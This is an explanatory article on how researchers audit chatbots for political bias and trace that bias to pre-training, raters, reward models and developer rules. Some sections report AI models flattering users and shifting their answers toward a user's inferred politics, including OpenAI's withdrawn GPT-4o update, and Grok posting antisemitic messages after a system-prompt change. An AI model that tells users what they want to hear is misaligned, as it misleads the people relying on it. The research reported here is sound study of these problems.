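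Gemini took one side in 7% of its answers and Grok in 73%, yet Mediaite calls them by far the most balanced models. Both have the same net lean, 7 points to the left, when right-only answers are subtracted from left-only ones. Grok's net lean is this small because its left-only and right-only answers mostly cancel out, so a user who asks a single question is much more likely to get a one-sided answer from Grok than from Gemini.

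The word limit clearly affects the result. Anthropic told the Post that Claude normally has more space for context, and Google and OpenAI said they couldn't reproduce the one-sided answers. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reran the test on two of the models and removed the restrictions step by step. The table shows the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments.

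| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's instructions | about 80% | 38.0% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No added instructions at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No added instructions or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The Post also instructed the models, "Do not give the essay a title". The rerun suggests that the word "essay" may have encouraged them to argue for one side, but the difference was within the margin of error.

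Still, Gemini fitted both sides into 30 words almost every time, so the limit doesn't make balance impossible. The short format shows which models leave out the opposing view when space is tight. That matters to people who want quick answers, but a model's short answers are a poor guide to what it would write at normal length.

The last row of the table depends on which questions are considered fair. The rerun kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This removed, for example, a question about using the US military to conquer new territory for resources. The percentages imply that 95 of GPT-5.5's 150 answers remained. About 65% of the 55 removed answers gave only left-leaning arguments, compared with 15.8% of the rest. Those one-sided answers are failures if "central" means giving both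 sides, but many of them are what a central model should say if it means staying close to public opinion.

An answer can also mention both sides and still favour one. On the questions that remained, GPT-5.5 presented both sides 81.1% of the time, but 72.6% of its answers favoured the left at least somewhat. Claude always presented both sides and favoured the left in 29.5% of its answers. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored the answers. One of them agreed with the Post on 178 of 180 labels, but those labels cover only which sides appear in an answer, and judging which side an answer favours is harder.

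### Long writing tasks

People also ask chatbots to write things for them. Before Sweden's September 2026 election, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as a speech, a letter or a policy brief. Most of the proposals came from online quizzes that match voters with parties. Each prompt had a neutral version, one that called the proposal a good idea and one that called it a bad idea. Six models wrote about 148,000 texts.

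Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each text as a refusal (about 1% of texts) or as one of five stances, from arguing only for the proposal to arguing only against it. The researchers scored the stances from 2 to −2, left out the refusals, and averaged the neutral-prompt scores for each model and proposal. GPT wrote mostly neutral or ambivalent texts on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok did so on only nine, and on 50 proposals most of its texts argued only in favour.

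To find out which parties the models resembled, the researchers calculated the average gap between each model's positions and each party's over 97 proposals. The quizzes' designers had assigned the parties' positions, often by combining expert opinion, party manifestos and the parties' own replies. Positions run from "completely agree" (2) to "completely disagree" (−2), with no neutral option. The table shows the gaps for three models and four of the eight parties, ordered from left to right.

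| Model | Left Party | Social Democrats | Moderates | Sweden Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.72 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| GPT | 1.78 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.92 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.57 |

All six models were closest to the centre-left Social Democrats, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. In Chalmers University of Technology's press release *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma says the models often end up near the middle of Swedish politics.

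That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a model with no political leaning would get similar numbers. If a party's positions are spread evenly over 2, 1, −1 and −2, a model that always writes a neutral text is 1.5 away from that party on average. So is a model that argues mildly for every proposal and therefore always scores 1.

The models seem to argue for much of what they are asked about. The five models other than Grok averaged 0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and 0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although the two proposals have opposing aims. They also averaged above zero on imprisoning children and on deporting people with dual citizenship. No model argued mostly against any proposal. The prompts probably encouraged this, since one of the "neutral" examples asks for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. A model can therefore be placed in the middle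 of the party system without writing moderate texts.

The finding about Grok is more secure because every model received the same prompts. On making health and education staff report undocumented migrants, Grok scored 1.22 and the others averaged −0.03. It scored 1.92 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act and −0.46 on a third legal gender, so it leaned conservative whether the proposal was conservative or progressive. Its individual responses varied, though. Of Grok's 77 texts on a third legal gender, 11 argued only for it, 20 only against it and 25 were neutral. The labels still need checking because the researchers had not finished comparing a sample of 540 with human judgments.

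An earlier US study using the same kind of writing task found that all its models were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. Bruinsma and colleagues suggest that Sweden's politics are generally further left, so a similar text ends up nearer the Swedish middle. The number of parties may also matter. With two parties, even a slight lean puts a model closer to one of them, whereas eight parties leave several positions near the centre.

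### The companies' own tests

When a Swedish prompt called a proposal a good idea, the models argued for it in 83–93% of texts, and when the prompt called it a bad idea, they argued against it in 97–99%. Anthropic's test of even-handedness uses similar requests. It pairs prompts from opposite political sides, such as requests for the case for and against a higher minimum wage, and compares the answers. On this test, a model is central if it helps both sides equally well.

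Anthropic designed the test and ran it on its own models, so the results are self-reported. eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* gives scores of 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. The test also records whether an answer acknowledges opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 did this most often, at 46%, compared with only 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models are older than the ones the Post tested.

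The scores depend partly on the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares Claude and a GPT model as graders. Claude marked down pairs in which both answers were helpful but one had better evidence or a clearer structure, and Anthropic thinks the two graders weighted such imbalances differently. Anthropic published the prompts and data along with this comparison.

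A model can score high on the paired test and still lean to one side on open questions. It could write equally good speeches for and against a higher minimum wage, yet answer "yes" whenever someone asks whether the wage should rise. The Post's test would detect that lean.

Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reports OpenAI's finding, using its own measure, that GPT-5 showed 30% less political bias than the company's earlier models. This figure is also self-reported, and it doesn't show how much bias remains. The later GPT-5.5 gave the most one-sided answers in the Post's test, but that doesn't contradict OpenAI's figure, because the models, questions and answer lengths all differed.

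### Simulated conversations

The audits so far measure what a model writes. *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, Burn-Murdoch's March 2026 analysis in the Financial Times, also estimates how chatbots affect people's opinions. It concludes that all the chatbots tested nudge people away from the most extreme positions. Grok moved simulated users towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek moved them towards the centre-left. In this analysis, a model counts as central if its replies lie between the views of hardliners on each side.

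The analysis took its opinions from the Cooperative Election Study, a large US survey, as Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) notes. The online magazine UnHerd describes and attacks the method. Language models played the users, and half of them were given views from the survey. After each conversation, Burn-Murdoch calculated a user's new opinion as

u_new = 0.8u + 0.2m

where u is the user's opinion at the start and m is the position the chatbot expressed.

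UnHerd calls the weights arbitrary, and the formula does build in part of the conclusion. Suppose users at −1, 0 and 1 talk to a chatbot at 0.2. They end up at −0.76, 0.04 and 0.84, so the gap between the outermost users shrinks from 2 to 1.6. If the chatbot were instead at 1, one of the extremes, they would end up at −0.6, 0.2 and 1, and the gap would shrink by the same amount. Any chatbot that gives everyone the same answer makes opinions converge under this formula. The analysis does measure m, the chatbot's position, and the finding that every chatbot fell between the extremes is informative.

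UnHerd also argues that chatbots flatter users and tell them what they want to hear, which would work against convergence. We can model this by making the chatbot's position, m, depend on the user's, u, so that m = a + bu. The user's new opinion is then (0.8 + 0.2b)u + 0.2a. If b is 0, every user hears the same position, and if b is 1, the chatbot's position shifts one-for-one with the user's. Opinions spread further apart only if b is above 1, meaning the chatbot's replies differ more than the users do. With a at 0 and b at 0.5, a user at 1 hears 0.5 and moves to 0.9, so a chatbot can pander to users and still moderate their opinions.

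A value of b between 0 and 1 may reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. Burn-Murdoch reports that hardliners moved towards the centre on average even when the chatbots knew their politics. *AI Pandering* (2026), a preprint, had language models play users with different politics in conversations with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. Both chatbots adjusted to the users' ideology, although the users never stated it.

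Some auditors treat any such adjustment as a fault. The company Vetto tests chatbots in long simulated conversations about Brazil's 2026 election. Its criteria include keeping the same position when a user applies pressure without offering new information, and not echoing the user's outrage.

But the formula leaves out how agreement affects confidence. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot may select material that reinforces a person's existing leaning, leaving them "more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world". A user at 0.5 who hears a good argument for 0.4 may hold the original view more firmly instead of moving to 0.48.

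The 20% weight is the weakest part of the analysis. According to UnHerd, it rests on a study in *Science* in which researchers instructed chatbots to persuade people. *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* (Myers and Rosenbluth, 2025) confirms that the chatbots had these instructions. The study, which had nearly 77,000 British participants, therefore can't show how much an ordinary conversation changes someone's views.

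Other evidence suggests that people move towards a model's position. The Western Journal's *Washington Post Investigates AI Bias, Finds Every Major Chatbot Is Liberal* (2026) quotes Jillian Fisher of the University of Washington, who found that people of either party were more likely to mirror a model's bias after a few interactions. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* covers an experiment with 1,912 people that also suggests this. These results make some movement plausible, but they don't establish a figure of 20%.

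UnHerd's doubts about simulated users also seem justified. Occhipinti and colleagues found that models exaggerated or reversed a group's real differences when told to answer as its members, and a simulated hardliner could be distorted in the same way. The Financial Times analysis is reasonable evidence that chatbots' replies are more moderate than hardliners' opinions, but it doesn't show that real hardliners become more moderate after reading them.

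### Slant as ordinary people see it

An auditor can also let the public define "left". An answer is then central if people across the political spectrum see it as unslanted. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall did this in 2025 by asking a nationally representative sample of 10,000 Americans whether models' answers seemed slanted. The Post later borrowed their questions.

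*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in the models. Because Democrats saw it too, Republican distrust of technology companies can't be the whole explanation. Many of the models could be prompted to take a more neutral stance, which more users trusted.

Hall told the Post that people preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their own party's position, and that they like it when a model describes all the different arguments. This is compatible with the low PRISM scores for disclaimers, which avoid taking sides without describing the arguments.

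Public perception has limits as a standard. The raters were American, and a Swedish sample might see no slant in the same answers. An accurate answer can also look slanted if the evidence favours one party's policy. The LessWrong post gives the example of tariffs, where there is ample evidence of harm that Republicans themselves used to cite.

### Real users' accounts

Most of these tests use a blank account or a direct connection to the model, but real users have a history with their chatbot. *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* (Kulp, 2025) reports that the models were "sensitive to steering" when answering questions about the 2024 US election.

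In the last four days before the 2026 midterms, a Princeton University team tested how users' real chat histories affected ChatGPT's answers. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026), 160 people in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension that sent questions through their own ChatGPT accounts. The extension asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. The questions covered candidates' positions, the Trump administration, voting advice and local election news. Two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated the answers from −3 (favours Democrats) to 3 (favours Republicans) without being told which ones had used memory.

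The repeated questions matter because ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary. The researchers took the average difference in slant between answers with and without memory, then subtracted the average difference between two answers under the same setting. Memory added 0.12 standard deviations to the difference in slant, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Answers also moved 0.10 standard deviations, or about 0.08 points, towards the user's own side. The team calls the results preliminary and says the numbers may change.

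This audit treats the answer the same person would get without memory as neutral. It therefore measures how far ChatGPT adapts to users, not whether its usual answer is left or right. When a Republican in Ohio asked whom to vote for, the answer was rated −1.5 without memory and 0 with it, so it moved towards the user's side and also became more balanced. A Democrat in Michigan got an answer rated 0 without memory and one rated −3 with it, which included a recommendation to vote for the Democrat. Both changes are many times larger than the average change.

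Only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice made an outright recommendation. OpenAI's objection to the Convovo test therefore has some merit, because ChatGPT seldom picks a candidate in normal use. Slant appears instead in what its answers emphasise.

The Princeton numbers also bear on the dispute over moderation, because ChatGPT seems to give most users of either party broadly similar answers. If each side's answers move by 0.08 points, memory puts the answers for Democrats and Republicans about 0.17 points further apart on a six-point scale. The users are presumably much further apart than that, so b in the formula above would be small. However, the audit covered single questions, and a long conversation could produce more pandering. Some personalisation may also remain when memory is off, because a model can often still see a user's name and approximate location. The audit did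 not measure whether anyone's opinion changed.

### How one model gets several verdicts

The Post and Swedish audits tested the same versions of two models. In the Post's test, 70% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, but in the Swedish audit the model was almost equally far from the Left Party and the nationalist Sweden Democrats. Grok 4.3 leaned slightly left in the Post's test and was the most conservative of the six models in the Swedish one. The audits differed in country, language, answer length and standard of comparison, so comparing them can't show how much each difference affected the results.

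The choice of standard alone can change an audit's result. Suppose 60% of voters want a small rise in the minimum wage and the rest want none, so the median voter wants a small rise. The table shows how three invented models would do.

| Model's answers | Sides presented | Average stance | Compared with the median voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always both sides, no conclusion | Balanced | Centre | No position to compare |
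| Always for a small rise | Only left | Slightly left | Identical |
| Half strongly for a rise, half strongly against | One-sided every time | Centre | Far away every time |

The population matters too, because it determines what counts as left. The Post scored support for single-payer healthcare, in which the state pays for everyone's care, as a left-leaning position. According to the LessWrong post, even conservatives widely accept such systems in most other English-speaking countries. A single model sold worldwide therefore can't be at the center of local opinion everywhere. It could come closer by always giving both sides, but someone would still have to decide which two sides to include.

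Balance and public opinion conflict most clearly as standards when opinion is lopsided. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades, so their answers lean left by both standards. But when the Post asked about conquering territory for resources, only Gemini offered an argument in favour. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* summarises that argument as a boost to the US economy. The Post's scoring counts Gemini's answer as balanced, although most Republicans would probably reject the position it presents as theirs.

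## Tracing a released model's position to pre-training, raters or developer rules

An audit of a released model can show its position but not the source of that position. GPT-5.5's short answers to the Washington Post mostly leaned left, and its pre-training text, its raters or OpenAI's rules could each have caused that. To tell these causes apart, researchers test a model before and after each training stage, or test the reward model by itself.

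### What these comparisons can attribute

Suppose a model argues for a higher minimum wage in 30% of its answers after pre-training. The figure rises to 50% after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and to 80% after preference training. Preference training therefore added 30 percentage points, but we can't tell from these figures whether the raters, their instructions, the answers they compared or the optimisation strength caused the increase.

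The 30-point rise also depends on the model's position when the stage began. Moving from 50% to 80% multiplies the odds of a "yes" by four. If supervised fine-tuning had left the model at 30%, the same multiplication would have taken it only to 63%. The final position therefore can't be divided uniquely into a share from each stage.

Pre-trained models are also awkward to test, because they tend to continue a question instead of answering it. Researchers have to prompt them in ways that produce an answer, for example by adding the word "Response:" or offering numbered options. Part of any change in a model's measured position after later training may come from the model learning to answer questions.

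A reward model is easier to test because it scores whatever text it receives. Its scores show which way training will push the policy, but not how far. Researchers can also train reward models from different pre-trained models on the same ratings. Since nothing else differs, any difference between the reward models comes from the pre-trained models.

### The first comparisons

Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, had language models write large numbers of test questions, then used them to compare models that had received different amounts of RLHF. Models with more RLHF stated stronger political views, for example on gun rights and immigration. The comparison varied the amount of RLHF and kept the type of model the same, which is good evidence that RLHF caused the difference. It couldn't show whether the raters held those views.

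Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared models with the public. Their test, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They read off the probability that each of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs gave to every option, and compared these probabilities with the answers of 60 US groups. The match on a question with N ordered options is

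1 − W/(N − 1)

where W, the Wasserstein distance, is the average number of steps by which probability has to move to turn one set of answers into the other.

This measure penalises a model for concentrating its answers on one option, as well as for bias. Suppose 40% of the public answer "a great deal", 30% "a fair amount", 20% "not much" and 10% "not at all". A model that always gives the most common answer scores 0.67, while one that picks among the four at random scores 0.83, even though it favours none of them.

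The table compares davinci, which had only been through pre-training, with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

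In these figures, the model trained on human feedback matches every group less well than the pre-trained model does, including the liberal, educated and wealthy people it is usually said to have moved towards. Its match with conservatives fell more than its match with liberals, so the gap between those two groups grew from 0.001 to 0.038.

Much of the general fall occurred because the model concentrated its probability on single answers. On most questions, text-davinci-003 gave one option a probability above 0.99, and its approval of Joe Biden was over 99%. When Santurkar and colleagues exaggerated each group's most common answer, the model's opinions resembled the most common views of liberals and moderates. A strongly optimised policy would show this kind of concentration, although the researchers didn't measure how strongly the model was optimised. The model's lean also varied by topic,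 and on religion it was closest to conservatives.

The raters may partly explain whose views OpenAI's trained models reflect. The groups these models matched best were similar to the InstructGPT contractors, who were mostly young and had degrees. The models represented people over 65 poorly, and almost none of the contractors was over 65. But the pre-trained models also represented that group poorly, so the choice of contractors can't fully explain this. AI21's model trained on human feedback also behaved much like the pre-trained models, which suggests that human feedback doesn't always produce the shift seen at OpenAI.

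Newer models don't all concentrate on one side. Gemini nearly always gave both sides in the Post's test, though a model can be as consistent in doing that as in taking one side. Before retraining, the open model in Terry's experiment still gave almost the same number every time on most of his political questions.

### Following a stance through training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) repeatedly tested versions of Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 with 3 to 8 billion parameters during training. They had each model answer 550 PRISM questions on 11 contested topics, five times per question, and used GPT-4o to estimate how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic.

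Supervised fine-tuning changed the models quickly, and the direction of the change depended on the example answers. Training on WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, raised the neutral share of the smallest Llama's answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, nearly all in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a dataset of artificial tasks and answers, raised the neutral share by 1 point and the supportive share by 15. Among the examples relevant to the test questions, 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive.

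GPT-3.5's neutral answers in WildChat probably reflect the ratings and rules OpenAI had already used to train it. A stance that a model learns from example answers can therefore still come from raters, though they are another company's.

The researchers then applied three kinds of preference training: PPO (which uses a reward model), DPO, and SimPO (a relative of DPO that doesn't measure drift from a starting model). The table shows the changes, in percentage points, after training on the UltraFeedback dataset.

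| Topic and stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, supportive | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Abortion, neutral | −5 | −13 | −10 |
| Immigration, supportive | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Immigration, neutral | −10 | −12 | −17 |
| Climate change, supportive | +20 | +1 | +27 |
| Climate change, neutral | −18 | −10 | −24 |

Bhatia and colleagues understate these changes by calling them minimal, since a rise of 27 points is not small next to the 38 points from fine-tuning. The neutral share also fell in all nine cases, by 13 points on average, so this preference training moved the models away from the centre. But UltraFeedback contains judgments by AI, so the table isn't direct evidence about human raters. On abortion, the one topic for which the paper plots both datasets, training on human comparisons from Anthropic also left the stances largely unchanged.

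Bhatia and colleagues' proposed explanation is that the preferred and rejected answers in such datasets usually take the same stance and differ in length, tone or style, so they contain little information about which stance to adopt. To test this, the researchers created pairs for 9,453 prompts in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive answer was always preferred, DPO raised the smallest Llama's support for immigration by 53 points and SimPO by 15. PPO changed almost nothing, but it moved the model further when the researchers weakened the penalty for drift. When the opposing answer was preferred, DPO moved the model only partway toward opposition, because few of the model's answers had opposed immigration to begin with.

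*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* instead varies the mixture of opinions in the training data, raising the share of answers typical of one group, such as Democrats, from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps, with the other group's answers making up the rest. The researchers trained three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters by five routes that combined supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO. On questions that the training data covered, all five routes produced models whose answers were more lopsided than the data. The effect was weakest when GRPO came last, and it largely disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. On other questions, the models moved in the same direction but less.

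The same study tested whether further training can remove a lean. It used eleven copies of a Llama model, which ranged from siding with Democrats 0% of the time to 99% of the time. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture brought every copy to about 50%, but DPO on an even mixture left them close to where they had started. The theory of reward training predicts this, because if each side wins half the comparisons, the two answers get equal rewards and the policy keeps its starting odds. So a perfectly balanced rater pool would not correct a model's existing lean. DPO brought an extreme copy back to the middle only when the data had a clear majority of opinions from the opposite side.

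A model's earlier political lean can still affect its behaviour after its default answers have become neutral. The researchers told models to ignore their earlier instructions and give the other party's answer. Among models trained in two stages, those that had been neutral throughout switched in 58% of the relevant cases, while those that had leaned Republican after the first stage and were neutral by the end switched in only 7%. Both kinds of model would have appeared centrist in an audit of their default answers.

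Together, these experiments suggest that preference training mostly strengthens or weakens stances from earlier stages, unless the compared responses take opposing stances. Zhao and colleagues used partisan pairs of this kind, and their models moved to new positions. How often a company's own comparisons include opposing stances is unknown, but many of InstructGPT's prompts had nothing to do with opinion.

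### Open checkpoints give different answers for different traits

Few developers release a model as it stood after each training stage. The OLMo 3 models were released this way, and researchers have used them to trace several traits. None of these traits is a political position, but the results show how much the stage identified as a trait's source depends on what is measured.

*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) reports that the share of biased results in OLMo 3 7B was 35.8% after supervised fine-tuning, 46.2% after DPO and 51.5% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Most of the growth was in biases the paper classes as shallow, while the share it classes as deep stayed close to its level after pre-training. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) finds that the distribution of units associated with social bias in the same model hardly changes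 after pre-training. Both results can be true if later training makes a model express more of what it had already learned.

*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026), which tests how strongly a model favours the harmless option, gives a counterexample. In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, this preference stayed flat until DPO and then jumped. In OLMo 3 32B Think, a model trained to reason at length, it stayed near the pre-trained level through the same sequence of stages. The Instruct model's DPO data compared chat answers, while the Think model's compared stronger and weaker reasoning. The jump therefore depended on comparisons about how an assistant should behave, not on DPO alone. This fits the finding that the answers being compared must differ in a trait for preference training to change it.

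Tracing a position to particular documents is harder. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) compares an earlier OLMo model's leanings on 32 US Supreme Court cases with the stances in data from its later training stages, and finds no significant correlation. But the preference dataset had relevant documents for only ten of the cases, so the comparison could easily have missed a real influence. Pre-training data contain far more text, which may be partly why Ceron and colleagues found a strong correlation there.

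### What reward models inherit

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined what reward models carry over from the language models they are built on. They tested ten leading open reward models, some built on Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as a reply to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then compared the scores of words psychologists associate with agency, such as "freedom" and "success", and words they associate with communion, such as "love" and "family".

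Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The differences were medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, a little under half a standard deviation). On average, a Gemma-based model's top ten replies included five communion words and no agency words, while a Llama-based model's included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. Before any preference training, the pre-trained Gemma and Llama models showed the same contrast in the probabilities they gave these words.

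The developers of the ten reward models had used different ratings and methods, so the researchers also trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using identical comparisons and settings. The gap between the two families was widest at the start. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, it narrowed for roughly the first third of training and then persisted. Across the runs, reducing the gap substantially took about 100,000 comparisons. Reward models based on Qwen still differed from both families after that many. Another team's pair of reward models still differed widely after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that team's method deliberately preserved more of the original language model.

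The cause is unusually clear in this experiment because the ratings were the same. The result also means that pre-training can influence a policy twice, first through the policy's initial output probabilities and then through the rewards. Keeping the policy close to its starting model limits only the reward's influence.

However, Christian and colleagues studied mainly one-word replies, and preferring "freedom" to "love" is very different from taking a position on the minimum wage. Their result shows that a model already has preferences before raters influence it, but not how much of its politics was there by then.

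### Why do factual reward models lean left?

In the nearest political equivalent, Fulay and colleagues trained reward models only on true and false statements. Nearly all of the models leaned left even though no partisan raters were involved, and larger models usually leaned further left.

Political content in the factual data is one possible cause of the lean. The researchers found it in only about 2% of one dataset and under 1% of the others, and the lean remained after they removed it. Another possible cause is style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contained more words like "not", a reward model could learn to score both lower. To test this, the researchers trained a very simple model that uses only short sequences of words. It reproduced the lean on the dataset of facts written by language models but not on the other three, so style may explain the lean only in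 that dataset.

The factual reward models' political lean doesn't seem to follow the strength of the evidence on each topic. If they leaned left because the evidence favours the left on some questions, climate change should show one of the strongest leans. The researchers' regression gives the difference in reward between right- and left-leaning statements on each topic, where a negative number means a higher reward for the left. The difference is −0.07 on climate change, −0.23 on labour unions, almost zero (−0.01) on the minimum wage and +0.15 on the death penalty. Some of this variation could also come from differences in the quality of the statement pairs.

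A fourth possibility is that pre-training text associates true statements with the way left-leaning people write about certain topics. Christian and colleagues' findings make this more plausible, and so does the stronger lean in larger models, which absorb more from their text. A direct test would be to train reward models from several pre-trained families on the same facts. Fulay and colleagues used only one family, Pythia, for their factual models.

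*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) makes the stronger claim that aligning a model at all makes it lean left. The rubric experiment by Gaebler and colleagues counts against a strong version of this claim, because changing two weights was enough to make three models conservative. A weaker version may still be true, in which developers who reward honesty and harmlessness without thinking about politics tend to get a left-leaning model.

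### When users rate answers to their own messages

In most of the examples so far, raters judge the same answers to a neutral question. ChatGPT users can also rate answers to their own messages with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025, this feedback helped cause a widely reported failure.

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 25. Users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed almost anything they said, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on sycophancy* that the update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thinks that together they may have contributed to the sycophancy.

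The new signal added a preference for pleasant answers, and Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's admission that the changes also "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal". OpenAI also said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers felt the model was slightly "off", but that favourable ratings in trials with real users persuaded OpenAI to release it. Those trials measured much the same kind of approval that the update had trained the model to win, so they were unlikely to reveal the problem.

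OpenAI's account doesn't prove that thumbs data were the main cause, because the company changed several things at once and describes its explanation as an early assessment. *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, a commentary on the episode, quotes former OpenAI researcher Ryan Lowe. He noted that this was the first time the company had added a reward based on such data, and he called any use of thumbs-up data risky.

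OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that with 500 million weekly users, "a single default can't capture every preference". But a model that can tell users apart doesn't need a single default to win approval. Suppose 60% of users want a higher minimum wage and 40% don't. Users press thumbs-up 80% of the time when an answer agrees with them, 50% when it gives both sides and 20% when it disagrees. Always arguing for an increase would earn approval 56% of the time, compared with 50% for always giving both sides and 80% for agreeing with each user.

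Pooling ratings doesn't prevent this because the Borda theorem applies to one prompt at a time. "I can't live on my wages, shouldn't the minimum go up?" and "Another wage rise will ruin my shop, won't it?" are different prompts. If the people who write them also rate the answers, a different group rates each prompt, and the two groups prefer opposite answers. The model may look moderate when averaged over all users, even though nobody receives a moderate answer.

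Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training increases agreement with users. Let p be the starting model's chance of agreeing with a user. Let m₁ be the average of exp(β r) over answers that agree, m₀ the average over answers that don't, and Z the average over all answers. Ideal training then changes the chance of agreement by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z

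Agreement increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. When β is small, this happens if agreeing answers have the higher average reward. When β is large, a few very highly rated answers can determine whether agreement increases. For example, suppose correcting answers all have a reward of 0.2, while 90% of agreeing answers have a reward of 0 and the other 10%, which flatter especially well, have a reward of 1. Agreeing answers then have the lower average reward, at 0.1. If the model initially agrees half the time, training with β at 1 reduces agreement slightly, to 49%, while training with β at 5 raises it to 85%.

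The paper then connects the rewards to raters' preference for whichever stance the user has expressed. Raters can have this preference without favouring either side of an issue, so a dataset with equal numbers of left- and right-wing prompts can still teach a model to agree with everybody. Raters might choose an agreeing answer because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's view. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the people who write the prompts also rate the answers, as they do with ChatGPT's thumbs ratings, but the paper doesn't test this.

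The researchers tested open reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake. Agreement had the higher average reward on 30–40% of prompts, so the reward models favoured correction on most prompts. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring of several replies, agreement became more common on the prompts where it had the higher average reward and less common on the others. Questions of values have no factual error for raters to penalise, so reward models might well favour agreement more often on them.

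*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) measures agreement with a user's stated stance at each stage of four open training pipelines. Agreement rose after pre-training in all four. It rose most sharply during DPO in OLMo 3.1 32B, where the effect of stating a stance grew from 19 to 42 points.

Shapira and colleagues derive a remedy, which subtracts a penalty from the reward of every answer that endorses a user's false belief. In the example with β at 5, a penalty of about 0.35 returns agreement to 50%, and they prove that this correction changes the trained policy as little as possible. But it requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and they acknowledge that neutrality is hard to distinguish from soft endorsement. Applying the penalty to the minimum wage would also mean extending it to beliefs that aren't false, and a developer who did that would be choosing by rule how often its model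 should side with users.

### Grok and its owner's aims

Elon Musk has said publicly that he wants Grok, the model made by his company xAI, to be less "woke" than its rivals. Business Insider reported in February 2025 that xAI's training documents instructed its raters, whom the company calls tutors, to look out for "woke ideology". This is unusually direct evidence of political instructions to raters, but it doesn't show how much they changed the model, because outsiders have no copy of Grok trained without them.

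In May 2025, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation, after an unauthorised change had led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A version published in July 2025 included an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI deleted the line within days, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages on X. Because a system prompt takes effect without new training, a company can quickly change a model's answers while the raters and their ratings stay the same.

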